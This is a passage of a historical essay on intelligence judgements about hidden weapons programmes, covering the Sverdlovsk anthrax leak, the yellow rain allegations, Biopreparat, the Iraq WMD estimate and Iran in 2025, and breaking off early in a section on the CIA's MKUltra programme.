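Satellites let American analysts count Soviet missile launchers, but not biological weapons, because a plant that makes them can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile use, but it has no independent inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

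In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. It said that spores from a military laboratory had caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and that Soviet-backed forces were spraying toxins on their enemies in Laos and Cambodia. Moscow denied both charges. The United States was right about Sverdlovsk but almost certainly wrong about Southeast Asia.

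### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

Anthrax killed at least 66 people in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow that is now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin when they handle an infected animal, and more rarely by eating infected meat or inhaling the spores. When the Western press reported the epidemic in early 1980, Soviet journals blamed tainted meat. US agencies attributed the outbreak to a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of the city.

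The Soviet explanation, that people had eaten contaminated meat, had some evidence behind it. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that spring. City authorities put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints confiscated and burned it. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading advocate of the Biological Weapons Convention, heard them with several colleagues, and the group found their case plausible but wanted more evidence.

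Meselson had been asking Moscow to let independent scientists visit the city. He got there with a team in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the team returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used sources that the KGB had missed or that outsiders held. These included a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, the names on gravestones, interviews with relatives, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and the city airport's weather reports, which were kept in an archive in Colorado.

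Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked out where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the week of 2 April. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in it. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away.

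The release can be dated to Monday 2 April from the cases of five army reservists and from wind records. The reservists lived and worked outside the affected strip of the city, but they had attended classes at a base next to Compound 19, and the classes began that morning. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. In the rest of April it blew that way in fewer than 2% of the airport's reports.

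Tainted meat would not explain why the cases lined up with the wind. It also fits badly with the evidence from Abramovo, the village at the far end of the line, where owners lost seven sheep and a cow but told the team that no person had caught anthrax. The earliest livestock death with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, a day after the first human illness. Other documents mention a sheep slaughtered in another village on 28 March, which would support the official account if the animal had anthrax, but no one has shown that it did. The autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

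People went on falling ill for six weeks, which had seemed to count against a leak because doctors thought that inhaled anthrax took two to six days to appear. But that figure was based on very few human cases, and experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the longest incubation among those who died was 43 days.

A cloud widens as it drifts, which helps explain why cases were not as concentrated near the compound as critics expected. The team calculated that between 300 metres and three kilometres, the dose on the centre line fell by a factor of 40, while the total dose across the cloud's width fell only by a factor of four. At a ceramics factory nearly three kilometres downwind, about 2% of the 450 people in one building developed anthrax. The team estimated that the release weighed between a few milligrams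 and nearly a gram.

The map showed where the spores came from but not what the staff of Compound 19 were doing with them. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours. The same review reports that witnesses put the deaths at about 105 and one article put them at a thousand, though Meselson's team thought the official list might include nearly everyone who died. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016) found no sign that the strain had been genetically engineered.

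### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused Laotian and Vietnamese forces of using toxin weapons with Soviet backing. The alleged targets were Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia and the Hmong, a highland people in Laos, many of whom had fought in a secret army organised by the CIA. Two US reports listed about 400 attacks between 1975 and 1982.

The evidence came mainly from refugees in Thailand, who described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people bleed, vomit and die. They also handed in leaves and bark with small yellow spots, which they said were the poison. An American laboratory then reported finding trichothecenes, toxins that certain moulds produce, in some of these samples and in blood and urine from alleged victims. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) is the fullest critical review. Both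 men had long been parties to the dispute, but much of their case rests on US government telegrams declassified from 1986 on.

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, found under a microscope that a sample of yellow rain was mostly pollen. All of the 100 or more spots and powders that several governments examined were also mostly pollen. US officials replied that the makers had added commercial pollen to the toxin to keep it in victims' lungs. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf. Pollen in a weapon made in bulk in the Soviet Union should have been evenly mixed and should not have come from Southeast Asian plants.

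Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, heard a description of the spots and concluded they were bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched bees leave their nests near Chiang Mai, flying too high to see easily, and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. In 1976, people in China's Jiangsu province had mistaken a similar shower for poison dropped by aircraft, until scientists from Nanjing identified it as bee droppings.

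The interviews also proved to be weak evidence. The early interviewers had spoken only to people whom their interpreters chose as eyewitnesses, and their questionnaire assumed the attacks had happened. From late 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments reinterviewed some of the same refugees. One man who had claimed to have seen six people die "with his own eyes" now said others had told him about it. A resistance leader had spent eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly occurred, and he had never seen one. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks in seven months and found no medical confirmation of any.

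Other laboratories could not reproduce the toxin results either:

| Laboratory | Samples | Reported to contain trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims | Nearly 40% |
| University of Minnesota | Blood and urine from 146 people listed as controls | 24 people (16%) |
| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental samples | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental and 20 medical samples | None |
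| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 samples | None |

The Minnesota laboratory had handled substantial amounts of the same toxins for years, so traces on its equipment could have contaminated the samples. A 1987 military intelligence report counted 24 positives among the controls, although the government had said that the laboratory found toxins only in samples from alleged attacks. On the report's figures, a positive result was only about 2.4 times as likely for an alleged victim as for a control, which is much weaker evidence than the government's claim implied. Even that difference is hard to attribute to an attack, because most refugees reached Thailand weeks after the supposed exposure, and in monkeys the main breakdown product became undetectable in the blood within hours. The magazine Distillations also reports that yellow-spotted leaves did not have significantly higher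 toxin levels than other plants in the region.

US military intelligence defended the charge by arguing that the toxins in the samples had decayed before other laboratories tested them, although the pure toxins are stable. It also argued that the attacks had largely stopped by the time the better interviews began. *Bee-Feces Theory Still Has No Sting*, a 1987 press commentary, stressed that the leaf samples were only part of the evidence. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reanalysed declassified material in 2007 and thought it was strong but not conclusive evidence that chemical or biological weapons had been used. Many Hmong survivors still say they were gassed, and some objected bitterly in 2012 when an American radio programme presented the bee explanation as settled.

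Defenders of the toxin allegation are right that bee droppings do not explain the deaths. Hmong villagers were dying, and disease, explosions, smoke and tear gas could account for the symptoms they described, but nobody can now establish the cause of each death. The stronger argument against a toxin campaign is that it should have left more evidence. Lethal attacks on the scale alleged would often have needed tons of toxin, and more than half of the interviews in Haig's report mentioned rockets. Refugees carried out many leaves, yet nobody recovered an authenticated chemical munition. A retired CIA officer wrote that he and his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers, including some who had fought in the battles concerned, and that none knew of any such weapon.

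The joint team reported in 1985 that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions, but the US government did not make this public. In 1987 it was still accusing the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987), and it never withdrew the charge.

Washington was right about Sverdlovsk and wrong about yellow rain, and Moscow was the reverse, so always believing either government would have led to one mistake. Meselson's doubts were justified for yellow rain but had led him to take the tainted-meat story about Sverdlovsk too seriously. Investigators settled both questions by going to the place and collecting data that could have contradicted them. At Sverdlovsk, they could not do this until the government changed.

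### Biopreparat and its defectors

While Western experts argued over these cases, the Soviet Union was running the largest known biological weapons programme. The defence ministry ran part of it, including Compound 19. Much of the rest belonged to Biopreparat, an agency the government created in April 1974, two years after signing the convention, and presented as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and included five large research institutes, three pilot plants and five production plants that could switch between civilian and military work. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics.

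Western agencies suspected a programme before 1989, and the US government had publicly accused the Soviet Union of having one since January 1984. But the agencies pictured a programme based mainly at a few military sites, and did not realise that a supposedly civilian network was doing much of the work. Some officials also doubted that a nuclear power would invest heavily in weapons that act slowly and unpredictably. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 partly for that reason, so these officials were mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders would reason as American leaders had.

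Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described the agency's purpose and size, and its work on plague that antibiotics could not cure. Like Penkovsky on missiles, he could report intentions, which satellite photographs could not show. The British and American governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who allowed their experts to visit four sites in January 1991. The experts saw chambers for testing aerosols and equipment that made little sense for the stated work. A technician at a virus institute in Siberia told them that staff were working with smallpox, but his superiors then denied it.

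Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy chief, later known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992. He had also run a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, so he could describe manufacture and military planning as well as research. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that the Soviet Union had prepared to load missile warheads with anthrax, plague and smallpox. He also recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans still had a secret programme of their own, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found them derelict or in civilian use.

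President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in April 1992, and physical evidence has since confirmed the core of both accounts. In 1995 newly independent Kazakhstan let American experts into the plant at Stepnogorsk, where they found ten 20,000-litre fermenters. The United States later paid to dismantle the plant. On an island in the Aral Sea where the Soviet army had tested biological weapons, American scientists found live anthrax spores in pits that held the army's discarded stock.

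Other claims rest mostly on Alibek's word, including those about missile warheads, the quantities of each agent, and work on combining smallpox with other viruses. He saw some of these things himself and only heard about others. He also suspected that the Red Army had spread tularemia, a disease carried by rodents, near Stalingrad in 1942, but he inferred this from old records. Later researchers have argued that wartime conditions explain the outbreak. His evidence is strong that a programme existed, weaker that its most advanced weapons worked or entered service, and very weak that anyone used them.

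### Why dual-use laboratories are hard to detect

Vaccine and anthrax factories both need fermenters, sterile air, filters and trained microbiologists, so a plant can be dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes. From the 1950s Soviet planners hid reserve capacity for biological weapons inside new civilian plants, such as one at Berdsk in Siberia. A state that can start production in wartime needs no large stockpile in peacetime, so inspectors may find nothing illegal. Iraq also hid its biological weapons programme behind civilian cover for several years.

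Vaccine research and weapons research can even involve the same experiments. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* (2023) describes how Soviet scientists made a harmless vaccine strain resistant to antibiotics, so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. The same change in a virulent strain would make the infection much harder to treat. The officials at Compound 19 who spoke of a better vaccine were describing plausible work that could also have been a cover.

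Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of weapons plants and 50% of ordinary drug plants in a secretive country have large fermenters and a guarded fence. A photograph showing both features multiplies the odds that a plant makes weapons by only 1.6, which raises a 30% probability to 41%. Suppose also that 30% of weapons plants but only 1% of drug plants have a bunker for filling munitions. If an inspector finds one, the odds rise thirtyfold, which takes the same 30% probability to 93%. The most telling features are usually indoors, where only visitors and staff can see them.

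Accidents sometimes expose a laboratory, but not reliably. In 1971 a smallpox outbreak around the Aral Sea infected ten people and killed three, apparently after a field test on the same island. The outbreak was not widely known until 2002. News of the Sverdlovsk outbreak took months to reach the Western press, even though the city had more than a million people.

### What the United States says about Russia now

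The U.S. State Department (2025), in its annual report on arms control compliance, assesses that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the convention. According to the department, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. The report contains no claim that Russia has recently used such weapons, and gives no probability or confidence level for the judgement.

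The evidence made public is indirect. Russia is renovating a defence ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. In its annual declarations under the convention, Russia reports "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research and has never mentioned its military sites. Outsiders cannot visit those sites, and Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

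A state with a weapons programme would do all of this, but a state that wanted only to protect defensive research and avoid embarrassment might do most of it too. The site's history makes the renovation more suspicious than it would be elsewhere, but not enough to support such a firm conclusion alone. The conclusion must therefore rest largely on secret intelligence, which the department's 2023 edition gives as the source of its evidence. The 2025 report is more cautious about Iran, acknowledging that permitted and forbidden work there are difficult to tell apart.

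Russia's foreign ministry dismissed an earlier edition in 2021 for lacking "any conclusive evidence", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Moscow's record on Sverdlovsk gives little reason to trust its denial, but yellow rain is a reason not to treat a repeated American charge as proof. In June 2026 Russia's defence ministry said that newly declassified US papers supported its own claims about military research at American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, as Xinhua reported in *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited a map of laboratories that studied the germs behind plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories study those germs too, so the map is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

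In October 2026, a death in Siberia raised some of the same questions. News reports said that Daria Shipilova, who worked at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, had died of pneumonic plague after an accident there. Russian officials denied an accident but did not say what had killed her (Young 2026, *Russia's plague lab mystery*). The US government formally asked Moscow for more information (Knox 2026, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*). Even if the reports are true, a death from plague at an institute that studies plague would be evidence of an accident, not of a weapon. An independent autopsy could test the claim of an accident, and the strain might bear on whether there was a weapon if it resisted drugs that work against natural plague.

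## Iraq: a programme missed in 1991 and imagined in 2003

US intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990. Partly because of that mistake, they wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, which it had in fact abandoned.

### What inspectors found after the 1991 war

In November 1990, while Iraq was occupying Kuwait, US agencies judged that it probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They thought so because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that it had been trying several ways of enriching uranium (concentrating the isotope needed for a bomb), including calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets.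 The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but later abandoned them as inefficient, so few Western analysts expected to find them in Iraq.

After the 1991 Gulf War, US agencies concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". They had also underestimated its biological weapons. Before the war they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to making 30,165 litres and loading agent into 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

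Much of this came out in 1995. UN inspectors had already confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. Then in August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The regime responded by releasing a large cache of documents and admitting to advanced work on the nerve agent VX.

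Kamel told UN inspectors in Amman that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons, and that its biological weapons and missiles were gone too. He said Iraq had kept designs and documents. He went home in early 1996 and was killed within days. US officials afterwards cited his defection mainly as proof of how much Iraq could hide. His account of the destruction rested on his word alone, and Iraq had kept no proper records to support it. But he had given the order himself, and the documents confirmed much of what he said about the programmes. He could not know what Iraq did after he left.

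### The 2002 estimate and the aluminium tubes

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. US agencies had never produced one devoted to the subject, and their last full assessment of all three programmes was in December 2000, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. The drafters finished in under a month. The estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It also stated that most agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

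The nuclear judgement depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a seized shipment. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Experts at the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear laboratories, thought they were casings for a small artillery rocket.

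The tubes Iraq was trying to buy had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in the 81-millimetre rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. As rotors, they would have been so inefficient that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and the Energy Department pointed out that no state seeking its first bomb had ever run that many. The CIA replied that Iraq would build whatever centrifuges it could, even if they were not ideal, and that the tubes resembled the rotors in some old centrifuge designs.

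The CIA also stressed that every agency agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. But Iraq had a rocket that needed the same tubes, so it might well have bought them without a centrifuge programme. The purchase was therefore weak evidence of such a programme, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Analysts could have discovered this in 2002. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, advised that the tubes were poor material for rockets, but its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story.

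Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It found the evidence inadequate, thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and called claims that Iraq was seeking African uranium "highly dubious". The Energy Department rejected the argument from the tubes but accepted the conclusion, partly because of reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. Those reports came from forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that nobody had pressured the department, but that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

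After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, a large US-led team, searched the country and questioned its officials. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991 and that the tubes were best explained as rocket parts. It still seemed odd that Iraq had demanded very precise tubes from abroad while accepting cruder ones from its own factories. The group attributed this to engineers who tightened the specifications because they feared blame for inaccurate rockets.

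### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Until 2000, US agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. They then judged that it did have them, largely because of one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. He said that Iraq was making biological agents in laboratories mounted on trucks. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. German intelligence did not let the Americans question him, and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not check his reliability because it regarded itself as a "conduit" and thought checking sources was the analysts' job.

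The estimate's drafters cited several sources for the mobile laboratories, but each of the other three had supplied a single report. One of them, introduced by an Iraqi exile group, had been exposed as a fabricator in May 2002, five months before the estimate. The Pentagon agency issued a warning but did not withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again. Another source took back his story in 2003.

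There were also reasons to doubt Curveball himself. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took. Analysts discounted this, suggesting that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. One foreign intelligence service warned in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator.

No agency dissented from the estimate's judgement on mobile laboratories, but CIA officers argued fiercely over it that December. An operations officer said that nobody had vetted Curveball, and that the supposed corroboration proved only that he had been to the places he described. The CIA's leading analyst on the subject answered that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and her view prevailed. A senior operations officer says he later warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy. Tenet denies this, and the deputy does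 not remember it. The commission found no sign that the doubts reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

The Iraq Survey Group found no mobile biological weapons programme. Two trailers captured by troops were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and UN inspectors had supervised the destruction of its main production plant in 1996. Curveball claimed he was present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. In 2011 he publicly admitted making the story up.

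### The chemical stocks

In early 2002 US agencies thought Iraq had 10 to 100 tonnes of chemical agent and had not restarted large-scale production. By October they put the stock at 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it made in the past year. The 100-tonne figure came from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons, and the 500-tonne figure came partly from the size of its stocks before 1991. The drafters admitted having "little specific information", but no agency dissented.

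The evidence for new chemical weapons production was mostly satellite photographs of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used the same type of truck to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons, that the number of shipments meant the army already had them in service, and that Iraq must therefore have made them recently. Even if each inference had been 80% likely, the chance that all three were right would have been only about half.

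The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee called this error "layering", because analysts built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty. The error also spread from one subject to another. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a programme, but Curveball's reports persuaded them that a state hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

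The apparent rise in truck traffic may have been an artefact of increased satellite coverage. In March 2002 US satellites began photographing Iraqi sites far more often, including depots they had not regularly covered before. Analysts started to notice the shipments at the same time, but many did not know that the coverage had changed. They had no earlier photographs for comparison.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and never resumed production. The trucks had probably been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. Troops did find old chemical shells, about 5,000 by 2011 according to the New York Times, but Iraq had made them before 1991.

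The agencies did better on missiles. They correctly judged that Iraq was deploying missiles that could exceed the UN's 150-kilometre limit, although they wrongly thought it had kept some older, longer-range Scuds. Analysts can measure a missile's range from outside the country, but they usually need a well-placed human source to learn the purpose of a dual-use factory. The CIA had no source inside Iraq reporting on these weapons after UN inspectors left in 1998.

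### Why Saddam Hussein kept his position unclear

Saddam at first meant to hide some of his weapons from the UN. When the 1991 inspections proved more thorough than he expected, he ordered Kamel to destroy the weapons in secret. Iraq kept no adequate records of the destruction, so it could not later prove that they were gone.

Saddam Hussein had two conflicting aims. He wanted the UN to lift the economic sanctions that were ruining Iraq, which required him to show that he had disarmed. But he also wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, to think that he might still have chemical weapons. He believed that these weapons had stopped Iran's mass infantry attacks and had helped to keep American troops out of Baghdad in 1991. He obstructed inspectors even when there was nothing left to find, because a complete inspection would have exposed his weakness. Before the 2003 war, one human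 source told US intelligence that admitting it had no such weapons would be tantamount to suicide for Iraq in the Middle East.

Like Khrushchev, Saddam bluffed from a position of weakness, but he also hid the truth from his own side. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew he had halted the programmes. He told his generals in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but many still believed in March 2003 that it had some in reserve. A spy among those generals might therefore have sincerely confirmed the American estimate.

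### How analysts came to be so certain

After 1991, analysts knew that Iraq could hide a large programme, and they came to treat signs that it had none as further deception. One CIA memorandum on the mobile laboratories stated that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the UN commission that disarmed Iraq after 1991, "indicate they are well hidden". Some conspiracy theorists reason the same way, counting failed searches as evidence for their claim.

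The earlier miss also left analysts worried in 2002 about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991", as the National Intelligence Council later wrote. Analysts expected American troops to face whatever weapons Iraq had. They leaned towards the worst case, as the missile gap estimators had, and did not tell readers they were doing so. In practice they required proof that Iraq had no weapons, when they should have required evidence that it did. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme, but they had almost no chance of getting one.

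British analysts made a similar mistake. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), from an inquiry led by Lord Butler, found that they had applied a different burden of proof to Iraq's declarations and sometimes leaned towards the worst case. In both countries, the public versions also carried fewer caveats. Butler's committee thought that the British government's dossier of September 2002 might have left readers believing that there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was, as PBS (2004) reported. The secret American estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omitted the words "We judge that".

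The inquiries disagreed about how far politics had shaped the estimate. The commission found no evidence of political pressure, and analysts told it that pressure had not changed their judgements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift from earlier assessments suggested but did not prove undue influence. The shift is suspicious, but Curveball's reports and the tubes explain much of it, and both reached the agencies before the push for war.

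Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had studied the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, thought the inquiries put too much blame on bad analysis. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the belief in active Iraqi programmes was the most plausible reading of what was known at the time. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held much the same belief. In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. He thought the larger fault was that analysts did not see that their confidence rested largely on Saddam's record and general behaviour rather than on specific reports, so they could not warn their readers.

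Saddam's obstruction of inspectors was evidence of weapons only to the extent that a disarmed regime would have been less likely to obstruct them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst starts with a 50% probability that Iraq had weapons, and thinks a regime would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time if it had weapons and 20% of the time if it didn't. Obstruction then raises the probability of weapons to 82%. If the analyst remembers that a disarmed Saddam might still have wanted Iran to think he had weapons, and so raises the 20% to 60%, obstruction raises the probability only to 60%.

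In twelve years, however, the agencies never wrote a paper on whether Saddam might have disarmed. The commission agreed the original suspicion was reasonable but thought analysts should have considered that possibility, as the analytic standard adopted afterwards requires. Jervis's defence is also weaker for the tubes than for the chemical and biological stocks. Only a few people in Baghdad knew the stocks were gone, whereas anyone could have looked up the rocket's dimensions and seen that the tubes fitted it.

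### Iran in 2025

In 2025 American and Israeli leaders disagreed with US intelligence about whether Iran was building a nuclear weapon. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In June Israel attacked Iran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a bomb within months. On 20 June President Trump said that Gabbard was wrong. The same day she said that Iran could make a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to, which was consistent with her testimony. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. According to the IAEA, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough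 for about ten weapons if enriched further. The stock was strong evidence that Iran could build a bomb quickly, but much weaker evidence that it had decided to, because a state that wanted only a bargaining chip, or the option of a bomb later, might have built up the same stock. Israel also cited secret intelligence about work on weapon components, which would have been better evidence of a decision, but it did not persuade US intelligence officials that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

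## MKUltra: a real programme that did not produce the capability

MKUltra, the CIA's secret search for ways to control human behaviour, also began out of fear of a capability that its enemies did not have. The programme was large and abusive, and the agency hid it for about twenty years. As far as the surviving evidence shows, nobody in it found a dependable way to control a person's mind. People now often cite MKUltra as a reason to believe other claims about secret techniques.

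### What the CIA thought its enemies could do

In 1949 Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary, confessed at a show trial to crimes that few people in the West believed he had committed. During the Korean War some American prisoners made statements for their captors, and a few refused to go home. CIA officers suspected that communist interrogators had learned to control minds. The historian Stephen Kinzer, who wrote a biography of MKUltra's director, told Congress in June 2026 that neither episode really involved mind control, according to the transcript in Rev's *MKUltra Congressional Hearing*.

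The confessions were weak evidence of a new technique because interrogators had long obtained false confessions by isolating, exhausting and threatening prisoners. Harold Wolff, a Cornell neurologist who studied communist methods for the CIA, and a colleague concluded in the mid-1950s that Soviet and Chinese interrogators relied on the same kinds of pressure and did not use drugs or hypnosis.

The agency had little other evidence. In 1951 American, British and Canadian intelligence officers met to discuss mind control and agreed that neither reports on Soviet activities nor Western research gave "conclusive evidence" of revolutionary progress. According to the meeting notes, published by the National Security Archive (2024), even small gains in knowledge would also justify the effort. The CIA had already approved its own programme, Project BLUEBIRD, in April 1950. The project sent teams of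 a psychiatrist, a hypnotist and a lie-detector technician to question defectors and suspected agents. In 1951 the CIA expanded the work under the name ARTICHOKE.

In April 1953 Richard Helms, a senior officer in the CIA's clandestine service, proposed the programme that became MKUltra. He argued that the research would show what an enemy could do and so help the United States defend itself. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, approved it ten days later with a first budget of $300,000. In a study two years later, the CIA could still only "assume" that Soviet scientists understood the strategic importance of LSD, the hallucinogenic drug that most interested the MKUltra team. The agency's officers were mirror-imaging, in that they saw the drug as a possible weapon and expected their opponents to do the same. One of them later recalled that the more the team worked with LSD, the less they believed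 that communists were using it for brainwashing.

### The ten kilograms of LSD

The same fear made CIA officials too willing to believe reports about the drug's supply. Sandoz, a Swiss company, was then the only maker of LSD in the West. In 1951 US military sources reported that the Soviet Union had obtained 50 million doses from Sandoz, and CIA officials did not learn for several years that this was false. In 1953 the military reported that Sandoz wanted to sell ten kilograms on the open market, enough for about 100 million doses. A committee of CIA and Pentagon representatives unanimously recommended spending $240,000 to buy all of it, and Dulles agreed.

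According to John Marks's *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* (1979), which draws on papers he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, two CIA men then went to Switzerland and met the president of Sandoz. He told them that the company had made only about 40 grams of LSD in the ten years since the discovery of the drug's effects. The supposed stock of ten kilograms was 250 times as large as everything Sandoz had ever produced. According to a 1975 CIA document, the US military attaché in Switzerland had confused milligrams with kilograms, overstating his figures a millionfold. If that is right, the ten kilograms were really ten milligrams, or about a hundred doses. Marks thinks the same mistake probably explains the figure of 50 million doses, which would have been about fifty.

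LSD is so strong that a suitcase could hold enough to affect everyone in the United States, so the mistaken report of 100 million doses, or ten kilograms, did not look absurd. But Sandoz made the drug from ergot, a fungus that nobody could then grow in large quantities, and an analyst who had asked how much ergot ten kilograms required would have had reason to doubt the report. The committee approved the money before anyone had put such a question to Sandoz, which answered it in one meeting.

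### What the programme did

MKUltra ran from 1953 to 1964 under Sidney Gottlieb, a CIA chemist. It aimed to develop chemical, biological and radiological materials for controlling behaviour in secret operations. Gottlieb gave Harold Abramson, a New York allergist, $85,000 to study how LSD could disturb memory, discredit people by making them behave strangely, draw out information and create dependence.

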